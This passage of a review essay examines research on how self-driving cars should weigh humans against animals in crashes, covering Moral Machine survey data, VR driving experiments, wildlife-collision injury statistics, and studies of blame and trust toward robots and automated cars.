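They also ranked single characters, using the random dilemmas in which one side had only one member. Respondents spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult man or woman, and a cat 16 points less often. The three lowest-ranked characters were the dog, the criminal and the cat, with the cat last. The gap for the cat is small compared with the species effect, probably because a lone character often faced several others. Respondents would often sacrifice a lone adult in that position too, which reduces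 the difference between the adult and the cat.

Agrawal and colleagues directly compare one human with one dog. They also ran a new experiment with paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The table shows the percentage of people who spared the human. Each range covers six versions of the dilemma, which differed in whether the car was heading for the human or the dog, and in whether the human was crossing legally, illegally or where there was no signal.

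| Human facing one dog | Moral Machine visitors | Paid participants |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 66–85% | 81–91% |
| Old man | 66–83% | 81–88% |
| Homeless person | 61–82% | 79–90% |
| Criminal | 37–56% | 63–78% |

The paid participants favoured the human more in all 24 comparisons. Some visitors to the website may not have answered seriously, or the two groups may have been different sorts of people. Awad and colleagues also found larger effects among visitors who had read the written descriptions, so those who had not may have misread the icons. Both findings suggest that the website's results understate how strongly people prefer humans to pets.

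Visitors to the website were about evenly split between sparing the criminal and sparing the dog, whereas most of the paid participants spared the criminal. Agrawal and colleagues think that people deny criminals some of the protection they give to other humans. If so, the dog ranks above the criminal more because people think poorly of criminals than because they think highly of dogs.

Crossing signals also affected people's choices. When the car was heading for a man, 81% of visitors spared him over the dog if he was crossing legally and the dog was not, but 66% did if he was crossing illegally and the dog legally. Among the paid participants, the share fell less, from 89% to 81%.

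The reanalysis also bears on whether people reason by adding up weights. Agrawal and colleagues started with a model in which every character had a value, and a group lost points if saving it required a swerve or if its members were crossing illegally. This is similar to weighted harm without the probabilities. The model's predictions were far off when a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. In five of the worst cases, it predicted that 64% to 75% of people would choose to kill the human, but only 20% to 37% did.

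Adding a separate principle that favours humans over animals, on top of the values of the individual characters, improved the model. So people seem to give some weight to being human as such, beyond the sum of those values. But that weight isn't absolute, because the signal still changed many people's answers. The model also describes average choices, so some individuals may well have put humans first every time.

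### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries, each with at least 100 respondents, by how similar their nine average preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

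Respondents in the Southern cluster preferred humans over pets, but much less strongly than respondents in the other two clusters. The national effects ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which means respondents spared the humans in about 65% of the species dilemmas at the low end and about 85% at the high end. National effects varied less for number and age. Awad and colleagues found possible explanations for some other national differences, such as a link between economic inequality and sparing people of high status, but they don't explain the variation in preference for humans over pets. A carmaker would need better data before adjusting its vehicles by country, since a country's result could be based on as few as 100 self-selected visitors.

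Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing humans over animals varied very little with respondents' gender, age, education, income, politics or religiosity. Men and more religious people were slightly more inclined to spare humans, but none of the six characteristics reversed the preference.

### What the pet dilemmas leave out

Designers can't tell from the Moral Machine's species dilemmas which of several rules for weighing people against animals the public prefers, even though those rules would require very different software. A person who believes in strict human priority would spare the human, but so would a person who gives a dog a hundredth of a human's weight, or one who wants cars to protect dogs whenever the added risk to people is below one in a million.

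Death was certain on both sides of every dilemma in the main Moral Machine analysis, so none set a small risk to a person against the life of an animal. Awad and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to assume a car knows exactly who is in front of it and who will die, but say they needed the assumption to keep the project manageable. The website had icons for injuries and unknown outcomes, but only in a separate mode where visitors designed their own scenarios. Awad and colleagues point out that respondents' preference for sparing people over animals agrees with the German ethics code, but this agreement covers only crash dilemmas.

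The brake failure also removes most of the choices that matter in ordinary driving. The car can't slow down at dusk, leave a larger gap or stop gently. No vehicle is close behind, and swerving carries none of the dangers that Davnall describes.

The choice of animals also limits the results. Visitors may have spared pets partly for their owners' sake. They might care less about a deer or a hedgehog, in which case the results overstate concern for most of the animals that cars kill. Some people might care more about a wild animal if it belonged to a rare species. Because the numbers on the two sides of a species dilemma were always equal, the results don't show whether people would let one person die to save several dogs, or how many dogs it would take. These gaps affect later work that uses the human averages as a benchmark, such as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language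 Models* (Takemoto, 2026), which compares language models with them.

A more useful survey would describe a dog in front of a vehicle that has another car close behind it, and ask how much risk to the driver behind people would accept to avoid hitting the dog. Most people find it hard to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, so the question might work better if it covered a whole fleet. For example, the survey could ask whether cars should brake hard for dogs if this saved 10,000 dogs a year and killed one extra person every ten years. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would help a designer set a risk threshold.

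### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to answer that a car should treat both groups the same. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the lack of this option made people appear to want cars to discriminate between people. Someone who is forced to choose between a man and a woman may not want cars to take sex into account.

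Their first study used samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain. After excluding people who failed attention checks, it had 2,352 participants, who answered one question per factor about how to program cars. About half had only two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those with two options saved the women, while 97.9% of those with three chose equal treatment. About 80% of those with three options also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every factor except the number of people.

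The third option in that study didn't mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray changed it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve, over one that also considered age, sex and status.

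In a reply published alongside the criticism, the Moral Machine team accepts that visitors couldn't explicitly ask for equal treatment, but notes that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when answering. If millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. They also argue that wording matters a great deal, since the equal option in the first study could just as accurately have described a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". With the less flattering wording of the second study, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

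The reply also contains new data from nine sliders that visitors could move after finishing a session to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint meant treating both sides equally. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most still favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally. For sex, fitness, swerving and whether people were inside the car, the most common answer was equal treatment. Answers clearly reversed only for status, where visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas but preferred on the slider to treat everyone the same.

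The sliders are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The software set each slider's starting position based on the visitor's own earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. The team found much the same pattern when it looked only at people who had moved the slider in question, but a person can move a slider and still leave it near the starting point. It remains unclear whether most people want cars to favour the young. Bigman and Gray's objection is also persuasive for social status, where the team's own data support it.

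Bigman and Gray didn't ask about animals, so their results can't refute the species result. Their argument also doesn't easily apply to animals, because it relies on a widespread belief that people should be treated equally whatever their age, sex or status. The German ban on weighing such traits is based on the same belief. Far fewer people believe that a car should treat a dog and a person as equals. The species slider let visitors choose equal treatment, and most still put humans first.

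Bigman and Gray point out that a car can treat people equally by ignoring their age and sex, or by not detecting those traits at all. But a car that ignored species and tried to save the most lives would hit one person to save two dogs. To avoid this, it has to tell people from animals, or at least recognise people reliably.

Their more general point about missing options does apply to animals. Most people probably wouldn't choose "treat humans and pets equally" in a survey, but they might well choose "protect the pet unless this puts people in real danger". The Moral Machine didn't offer this option, and couldn't have without adding risks smaller than certain death. Its forced choices may have correctly shown that people put humans first, without showing how much they would do for an animal when the risk to people is low.

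### Approving of a car and buying one

People may also want their own car to behave differently from other people's cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who also worked on the Moral Machine, studied this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In six online studies, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, and they liked the idea of others buying such cars. For themselves, however, they preferred a car that would protect its passengers above all else.

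Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers and were less willing to buy a car under such a law. The researchers concluded that a rule meant to save lives could lead to more deaths if it put people off buying cars that are safer overall.

These studies covered only trade-offs between people, so they don't show whether anyone would refuse to buy a car that protects animals. Buyers would presumably object even more to a car that put its passengers at serious risk for a dog than they did to one that would sacrifice them for other people. But hard braking puts much of the danger on the driver behind, so a dog lover might happily buy a car that brakes hard for dogs and leave strangers to bear part of the risk. Sales could then make such cars look more acceptable than they are.

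For everyday trade-offs, inconvenience could instead explain the gap between what people approve of and what they buy. Many people might tell a survey that cars should slow down for deer, then choose the service that gets them home sooner. Singer and Tse have a similar worry, that more ethical manufacturers would lose sales. In their 2020 reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team wrote that researchers could collect only hypothetical choices, because nobody could yet observe what consumers did. Now that robotaxis carry passengers, a company could offer some riders a route that avoids wildlife at dusk but takes a few minutes longer, and count how many accept. This would test how much people care about deer much better than another hypothetical question about a car with no brakes.

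## Driving experiments with people and animals in the road

People in driving simulators mostly make the choices that survey respondents say they would make. If they have to hit either a person or an animal, they usually hit the animal. Drivers who meet an animal on a real road are less predictable, and many swerve, although road authorities advise against it. An automated car could follow that advice every time, so its designers have to decide whether to copy people's choices, their reflexes, or neither.

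### A choice between two lanes

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people wear a headset and drive a virtual car down a two-lane suburban road in fog. An obstacle appeared in each lane, and participants, who couldn't brake, used the arrow keys to choose which one to hit. The car stopped responding about 15 metres before impact, so nobody could avoid the choice by zigzagging, and the screen went black just before the collision.

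There were 17 obstacles. The animals were a dog, a goat, a deer and a wild boar, and the humans included a boy, a man and a woman. The others were objects, such as rubbish bins and hay bales, and groups of people and animals. Sometimes one lane was empty, so the researchers could count hitting the obstacle in the other lane as a mistake. Each person made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

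### One value for each obstacle

The researchers then tried to predict the choices with a value-of-life model, which gives each obstacle a single number. The model subtracts one obstacle's value from the other's and converts the difference, d, into the chance that a driver spares the more valuable one:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When drivers had four seconds to decide, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5% chance that a driver would spare the boy rather than the man. The full model also adjusts for the car's starting lane and any general preference for left or right.

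The model correctly predicted 91.6% of the four-second choices that the researchers had not used to fit it. Guessing would get about half right. A more complicated model, with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairings, did slightly worse, at 89.3%, so a single ranking fits people's choices quite well.

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks because many of the pairings were easy. Any sensible model would predict that people would hit a bin rather than a child. Sütfeld and colleagues also excluded three participants whose choices contradicted the model more than half the time. Including them would probably have lowered the accuracy by only a percentage point or so, but they may have been the people who valued animals unusually highly.

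The data also provide little evidence about how people rank different animals. A model with one value for all animals, one for all single humans and one for each of the other categories predicted 91.2% of the choices, almost as many as the model with a separate value for every obstacle. The dog had the highest value of the four animals, but each pairing appeared only about six times at each speed, so a direct comparison between the dog and the goat depends on a few choices.

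A bigger problem for designers is that these values, like the Moral Machine's results, can't supply the weights that a weighted-harm planner needs. They measure how consistently people spare one obstacle rather than another, not how much worse people think it would be to hit it. Adding ten to every value would leave all the predictions unchanged, so it makes no sense to say that the boy counts for 1.3 times as much as the man.

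### What time pressure does

When the lane beside them was empty, participants still hit the obstacle in 12.0% of trials if they had one second to decide, compared with 2.8% if they had four. With one second, the model's accuracy fell to 80.8% and the gap between the highest and lowest values halved. The gap probably narrowed because participants pressed the wrong key more often when rushed, although Sütfeld and colleagues could not rule out that participants' preferences had weakened.

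Drivers in a more realistic simulator did even worse. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, put 32 people in a full-size car surrounded by screens and had them drive at 45 mph. Five pedestrians appeared out of the fog two seconds ahead. When one pedestrian was approaching from the left, only 43% of drivers steered away from the five and hit the one. When nobody was on the left, only 62.5% avoided the five.

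The second result can hardly reflect a moral preference for hitting five people. Some drivers probably had too little time to notice the gap, and Samuel and colleagues had also told everyone to stay in the right-hand lane. Each group had only 16 drivers, so the percentages are rough, but they are still a good reason not to treat everything a driver does in an emergency as a moral choice. The later simulator study *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* also considers whether such results come from steering reflexes.

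### Groups of people and self-sacrifice

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) used a similar virtual car in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* to study how people choose between groups of different sizes. They analysed the choices of 189 people, who had four seconds to pick a lane at 36 km/h. All the obstacles were human, so the study can't show how people weigh animals against people.

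Participants nearly always hit the smaller group. Only 7 of the 189 participants hit two people to spare one, and 12 hit four to spare one. They also tended to spare younger people. To check whether this was because children are shorter, the researchers added a kneeling adult as tall as the child, and participants still favoured the child. Most were willing to drive onto a pavement and kill one person there to save several in the road. This surprised the researchers, who had expected participants to be more reluctant to hit someone on the pavement.

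In another test, one lane ended at a cliff, and participants could save the people in the other lane only by driving over the edge. About half did so even when few people were at risk. The results best fitted a model in which people sacrifice themselves to save five or more others.

Faulhaber and colleagues describe this behaviour as utilitarian, meaning that people try to do the least total harm. They suggest participants may have counted years of healthy life as well as lives, which would explain the preference for children. If so, an animal's lifespan and capacities might matter too, but the study included no animals, so it can't test this.

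### When nobody can get hurt

Some of the people who drove into the group instead of over the cliff said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. They were thinking about injuries, while the researchers had described the task as a choice about deaths. Other participants may have been more interested in the headset than in the dilemma. But some people dropped out because they disliked hitting virtual humans, so not everyone thought of it as a game.

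The missing brakes are a more serious problem. A car at 36 km/h travels 40 metres in four seconds, but on a dry road a driver who took a second and a half to react could stop in little more than 20 metres. In real life, nearly everyone would brake and could stop without killing anyone.

In *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers, Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) report other criticisms of the 2017 experiment. Participants steered with a keyboard, heard a tone that warned them to decide, and didn't know why they were in the car. They also knew that another dilemma was coming, unlike a driver who comes across a deer on the way home at night.

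Virtual reality may add little to what a questionnaire shows about how drivers choose between hitting humans and animals. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) gave 85 people such choices, sometimes as a virtual street and sometimes as text. Some wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose, while others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. The choices were much the same across these conditions, and people valued animals far below humans in general. In a second experiment, with only human obstacles, a limit of under two seconds weakened people's preferences.

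This agreement supports the Moral Machine's main result, that people put humans before pets. But pressing a key while wearing a headset may be just another way of saying what one would do. In other dilemmas, the method greatly affects the results. In one experiment described by Pucci and Gagliardi, 70% of participants pushed a man off a virtual footbridge to save others, while only 20% said in a survey that they would.

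### How drivers react to real animals

Drivers on real roads can brake for animals, and most say they do. *Contradiction and Complacency Shape Attitudes towards the Toll of Roads on Wildlife* (Ramp, Wilson and Croft, 2016) surveyed 156 people who drove through a national park near Sydney. To avoid an animal, 78% said they braked and 49% said they swerved. Almost half said their reaction depended on the animal's size. In a more recent Australian survey, Suncorp Group's *Aussie Drivers on a collision course with wildlife this winter*, one driver in five said they would swerve. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that drivers now swerve less.

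Swerving injures people. Smoot, Zielinski and colleagues (2010), in *Patterns in deer-related traffic injuries over a decade*, examined the records of 157 patients treated at a Minnesota trauma centre after crashes involving deer. Of the 85 who had been in cars, 64 were hurt when the driver swerved and 21 when the car hit the deer. The two groups' injuries were about equally severe.

The figures leave out drivers who swerved and were unhurt, so they don't show that swerving is three times as dangerous as hitting a deer. If drivers swerve around three deer for every one they hit, swerving and hitting the deer would be equally likely to put someone in hospital. Smoot and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and suspect that swerving may work well for motorcyclists, since only 6 of their 72 motorcycle patients had swerved.

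The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report *Nonfatal motor vehicle animal crash related injuries* estimates that crashes involving animals injured 26,647 vehicle occupants a year in the United States in 2001 and 2002. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Animals blamed for many highway injuries*, half of them were hurt by hitting the animal and half by swerving to avoid it. Ann Dellinger, who worked on injury prevention at the CDC, said the agency could not tell whether braking or swerving was better.

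By contrast, *Trends and Characteristics of Human Casualties in Wildlife–Vehicle Accidents in Lithuania, 2002–2022* attributes 78.8% of injuries to a direct hit with nothing further happening, and only a few per cent to failed attempts to avoid a crash. Every fatal crash began with a direct hit. The animals may have been larger, or the records may leave out cars that swerved into a tree without touching an animal. Either way, hitting an animal is not safe in itself. Williams and Wells (2005), in *Characteristics of vehicle-animal crashes in which vehicle occupants are killed*, studied 147 fatal American crashes and found that many cars hit the animal and then ran off the road.

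### Where the advice and the reflex part

Motoring clubs, like the authorities in Manitoba and South Australia, tell drivers to brake and not to swerve. *What to do in an animal crash*, from the Queensland club RACQ, recommends slowing down in a straight line because a driver who swerves may lose control. RACQ's *Animal collisions up by 25% on Queensland roads* adds that a swerving car may hit another vehicle or a roadside object.

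Since nobody has counted the harmless swerves, this advice rests more on physics and caution than on injury statistics. It still seems right for most drivers, who can't check the next lane, judge their tyres' grip and steer accurately all in about a second. Davnall's argument for braking in a straight line also supports it. The advice is least reassuring when the animal is a moose. Smoot and colleagues cite a study of moose collisions in which 9% of the patients died.

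Drivers who know they should brake and stay in their lane can still swerve by reflex when a kangaroo jumps out. An automated car has no such reflex unless its designers build one in or it learns one from recordings of human drivers. If its designers program it to brake and stay in its lane, it will do so every time.

The advice not to swerve is meant for human drivers, and some of the reasons for it apply less to machines. An automated car can monitor the next lane before any animal appears, and can keep its steering within the limits of its tyres' grip. A small movement into a lane it knows to be empty might spare the animal with little risk to anyone. Designers could therefore allow some changes of direction and still serve the purpose of the advice, which is to stop people from dying to save an animal. The Minnesota data can't help them decide how hard to brake when another car is close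 behind, because the data divide crashes only into those where the driver swerved and those where the vehicle hit the deer.

Drivers also fail to follow advice long before an emergency. In the Sydney survey, 83% said they drove more slowly when animals were around. Ramp and colleagues also measured traffic in the park. Cars entering in the early morning and late evening, when animals are most active, averaged up to 25 km/h above the speed limit. The measurements covered all traffic, so they don't prove that any particular respondent was wrong. At 85 km/h in a 60 km/h zone, a car needs about twice the braking distance it would need at the limit.

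### Should machines copy people?

Sütfeld and colleagues argue that moral judgements depend heavily on context, so a car's rules for road accidents should come from human decisions in similar situations. They proposed value-of-life models for this purpose, and think the public would trust a simple scale more than a neural network that nobody can inspect. Faulhaber and colleagues also argue that cars will need public acceptance, and that society will judge them by its own standards.

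In Popular Science's *What moral code should your self-driving car follow?*, Sütfeld describes a car that can either kill a dog with near certainty or spare it at a 5% risk of a minor injury to a person. Sütfeld says that always favouring the person "might just not feel right for many". This is a reasonable objection to strict human priority, but the experiment didn't test it, because every collision was certain. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians, and found that the answers changed with the risk of injury to each. A similar experiment with a dog would test Sütfeld's claim.

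Keeling (2017), in a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects that what people do in a collision doesn't show what a car ought to do. People think badly under pressure, so we can expect better decisions from engineers, who have time to reflect. Keeling would start from a developed moral theory, such as utilitarianism or contractualism (roughly, the view that right actions follow principles people could justify to each other). Faulhaber and colleagues themselves warn that imitating drivers may commit the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what is right from what is the case.

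In their 2018 *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues say they would use the measured values as a starting point that laws and moral rules could override, and deny wanting cars to copy people unthinkingly. They also point out that choices made in four seconds were highly consistent, and that moral theories conflict and rarely provide numbers. They add that such theories may neglect things that experiments could reveal, such as the value of animals.

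Keeling is right about the inference. Some human behaviour is a bad model, including some of the ways drivers treat animals. *Road ecology of a Chihuahuan Desert snake community* cites several studies in which drivers deliberately ran over snakes. No sensible designer would copy that, or the speeding at dusk. Designers need some other standard for deciding which human choices to keep, and that standard, rather than the behaviour, has to justify the rule.

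Sütfeld and colleagues are also right that a theory alone can't determine how much weight a planner should give a wild boar. Their experiment doesn't determine this either, because it ranks obstacles without measuring how much risk people would accept to save one.

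## Experiments on blame and trust when a machine makes the choice

People mostly think a robot and a human should do the same thing in a dilemma, but they sometimes blame the two differently. A carmaker therefore can't assume people will forgive its cars for everything they forgive in a driver. But the differences in blame are smaller and less reliable than the early results suggested, and they come from experiments with human victims.

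### A runaway train in a mine

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to compare how people judge humans and robots that face the same moral choice. They ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the scenario, four miners are trapped on a train that has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. Some participants read that a repairman had to decide, and others read that an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" did.

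Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. They generally thought the repairman was allowed to switch the train, yet they blamed him more for switching it than for leaving it alone.

Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, ran three larger experiments to test whether the robot's appearance mattered. Most participants saw the story with drawings of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary computer system. They rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible. The table gives the average ratings from the two experiments that reproduced the 2015 pattern.

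| Experiment and agent | Blame for sacrificing one | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 633 people, human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| 633 people, mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| 423 people, text only, human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| 423 people, text only, robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 423 people, with picture, human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| 423 people, with picture, mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the robot only about 4 to 7 points more than the human for doing nothing, but 16 to 27 points less for making the sacrifice. The pattern therefore comes more from leniency when robots act than from harshness when they do nothing. Some of this leniency may not be real, because roughly a quarter to a third of the people who judged a machine said that blaming it made no sense, and many of them set the blame slider to zero. Excluding these people reduced the number of zeros but did not remove the pattern.

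The largest of the three experiments, with 941 people, failed to reproduce the result. Participants blamed the mechanical robot 13.4 points more for acting than for doing nothing, similar to the 18.1-point difference for the human. Malle and Scheutz reply that a small but real effect will sometimes fail to appear. This is true, but the evidence from the successful experiments isn't very strong either. For the text-only comparison, Malle and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.031, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result about 3% of the time. But their test statistic gives about 0.06 on the usual two-sided test, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The comparison with pictures gives 0.08.

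Two other details should make designers cautious about relying on the pattern. It disappeared when participants were told that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto a side rail. In 2015, participants' judgments of whether the choice was morally wrong also differed between the human and the robot, but that difference did not recur in any of the three later experiments.

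Malle and Scheutz conclude that people judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a human, and judge only a mechanical-looking robot differently. But in the 633-person experiment, the difference between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). If the conclusion is right, people would hold a home robot with a face to a different standard from a robot lawnmower.

The pattern does not seem to be limited to Americans. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared participants in the United States and Japan and found that people in both countries blamed a robot more than a human for failing to make the sacrifice.

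### When people are reminded of the programmers

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave the mine story to 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Some judged the repairman and some judged the robot. Others read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and judged either the robot or the engineers.

| Who participants judged | Sacrifice is permissible | Should make the sacrifice |
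|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The results for the repairman and the robot were similar, and the 5.6-point gap in the right-hand column is small enough to be due to chance. Chen and Xie therefore did not reproduce the 2015 finding by Malle and colleagues that people expect robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save several. The wording may be partly responsible, because Chen and Xie asked about directing the train "toward the single miner", the phrase that had removed the difference in blame. However, they also report that Malle's group found similar norms for humans and robots across thirteen studies published in 2025. People still blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing.

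Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by 8 to 13 points compared with mentioning the robot alone. Compared with the repairman version, the drop was about as large when people were asked whether the sacrifice was permissible. It was only 5 to 8 points when they were asked whether the agent should make the sacrifice, and that difference could be due to chance. Most people still approved of the sacrifice in every version, so these results don't show that the public rejects such programming.

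Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a tragic exception but dislike turning it into a standing policy, or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. The difference matters to a car company because a different rule about dogs might satisfy people who dislike the policy, but people who object to a machine deciding would dislike any rule. Participants' written comments support both explanations to some extent. The share who objected that robots lack moral agency rose from 7.6% to 12.4% when the story mentioned the robot's programmers, but a language model sorted the comments, and Chen and Xie treat this analysis as exploratory.

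People can also think that a human and a machine should make the same choice, yet blame them differently for not making it. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80% of participants said that a drone should launch a missile to stop a terrorist attack, even though the strike endangered a child. This held whether a human pilot or a machine was in charge. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, which summarises that work, people blamed the pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for either. The researchers suspect that people see a pilot, but not a machine, as part of a chain of command that can justify a decision.

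People do not always want robots to save the greater number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people in which a robot could rescue either one innocent victim or the two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably for saving the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. Doing nothing was not an option in this rescue, unlike in the mine, which may explain why people no longer seemed to expect the robot to save more lives.

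### Blame shared between a driver and a car

The robot in the mine chooses between known outcomes, but most real crashes involve a mistake, and in many cars either the human or the machine can make one, or both can. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) studied cars with a primary driver that controls the car and a secondary driver that watches and can take over. The machine is the primary driver in Tesla's Autopilot and the secondary driver in Toyota's Guardian.

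In one scenario, both drivers make a mistake. The primary driver keeps the car on a course that will kill a pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to swerve into an empty lane. On a 100-point scale, participants rated how much each driver was to blame and, in the early studies, how much each had caused the death. The table shows how many more points they gave the human than the machine.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
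|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Car hits five people instead of one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

All five differences are in the same direction and are unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap was tiny in Study 5, whose sample best represents the American public. Awad and Levine worry that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when a driver is also at fault, but a difference of less than three points is weak support for that.

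A machine gets much less blame when a human shares control. In Study 2, participants gave a fully automated car or its maker 75.6 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian. This fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching the machine, and to 48.5 when the machine was watching a human. A robotaxi has no human driver, so its company would probably receive blame close to the highest figure.

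The results were different when only the secondary driver erred. The primary driver was on a safe course, but the secondary driver took over and steered into a pedestrian. The secondary driver got 64 more points than the primary driver in Study 1 and 58 more in Study 2, and it made no reliable difference whether the secondary driver was human or machine.

If a system overrides the driver to avoid a dog and kills a cyclist, it would probably get most of the blame because it alone made the mistake. If the system and the driver both fail to brake for the dog, they share the blame. A company that wanted only to avoid blame might therefore build a system that does little to protect animals, even if a better one would save many dogs at almost no risk to people.

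More recent work gives less reason to think that people judge machines leniently. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people on automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less. That could explain why a human monitor reduces the blame on a car, but the studies found that a machine reduces the blame on a human just as well.

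Older studies disagree even about crashes with a single driver. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an automated vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged the automated vehicle's crash more harshly and thought its victims deserved more compensation. Because these results conflict, a designer should probably assume that people will blame a machine about as much as a person for a clear mistake, and more when no person is there to share the blame.

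### Trust in skill and trust in values

Few experiments measure trust in a car's abilities separately from trust in its priorities. A passenger may doubt that a car can see a dog in time, or that it gives the right weight to the dog and to the people nearby. A better sensor might settle the first doubt but would not change the car's priorities.

Malle and Scheutz also asked participants how much they would trust the agent as a co-worker, how comfortable they would be relying on it in a dangerous task, how intelligent it seemed and how much its co-workers liked it. In the 633-person experiment, participants rated agents that diverted the train more highly than agents that did nothing, even after the researchers took blame into account. People blamed the repairman more when he made the sacrifice, but they also found him more trustworthy and intelligent. A company that chose a rule only to minimise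 blame could therefore make a car that people trust less.

The experiment can't show which kind of trust changed, because the four ratings rose and fell together so closely that the researchers combined them into one score. Participants may have shared the agent's priorities, or simply thought an agent that acts in an emergency is more capable than one that freezes. For the 423-person experiment, Malle and Scheutz report only that people rated the human more favourably than the machines, at 4.9 against 4.1 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the agent had acted.

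The reluctance to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people looks more like a matter of values. The people surveyed had no reason to doubt that the car would do as promised, but were unsure they wanted it to. However, willingness to buy a car depends on self-interest as well as trust, so someone may refuse to buy one because they trust it to protect the greater number.

Some people may not want a machine to make moral choices under any rule. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which participants disliked machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines lack a complete mind. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that people object only to particular decisions. For example, people accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but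 reject the same decision by a machine nurse, yet they accept either nurse disobeying orders that would violate the patient's autonomy. This is more encouraging for designers because it implies that the content of a rule can affect whether people accept a machine's decision.

When a machine harms an animal, observers often can't tell whether it failed to avoid the animal or chose not to. If a robotaxi runs over a dog, its sensors may have missed the dog, its software may have predicted the wrong path, or its planner may have given the dog no weight. People may assume that the car never saw the dog, but a Waymo car killed a dog that it had detected. A rider who makes that assumption may also wonder whether the car would see a toddler. A rider who learns that the car saw the dog but braked less hard to protect the driver behind might trust it more with people and less with pets. An experiment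 could test this by giving participants different explanations for the same crash, then asking separately about the car's skill, its priorities and whether they would ride in it.

### If the victim is an animal

Researchers do not seem to have run any of these comparisons between human and machine agents with an animal as the victim. The results with human victims still allow some guesses.

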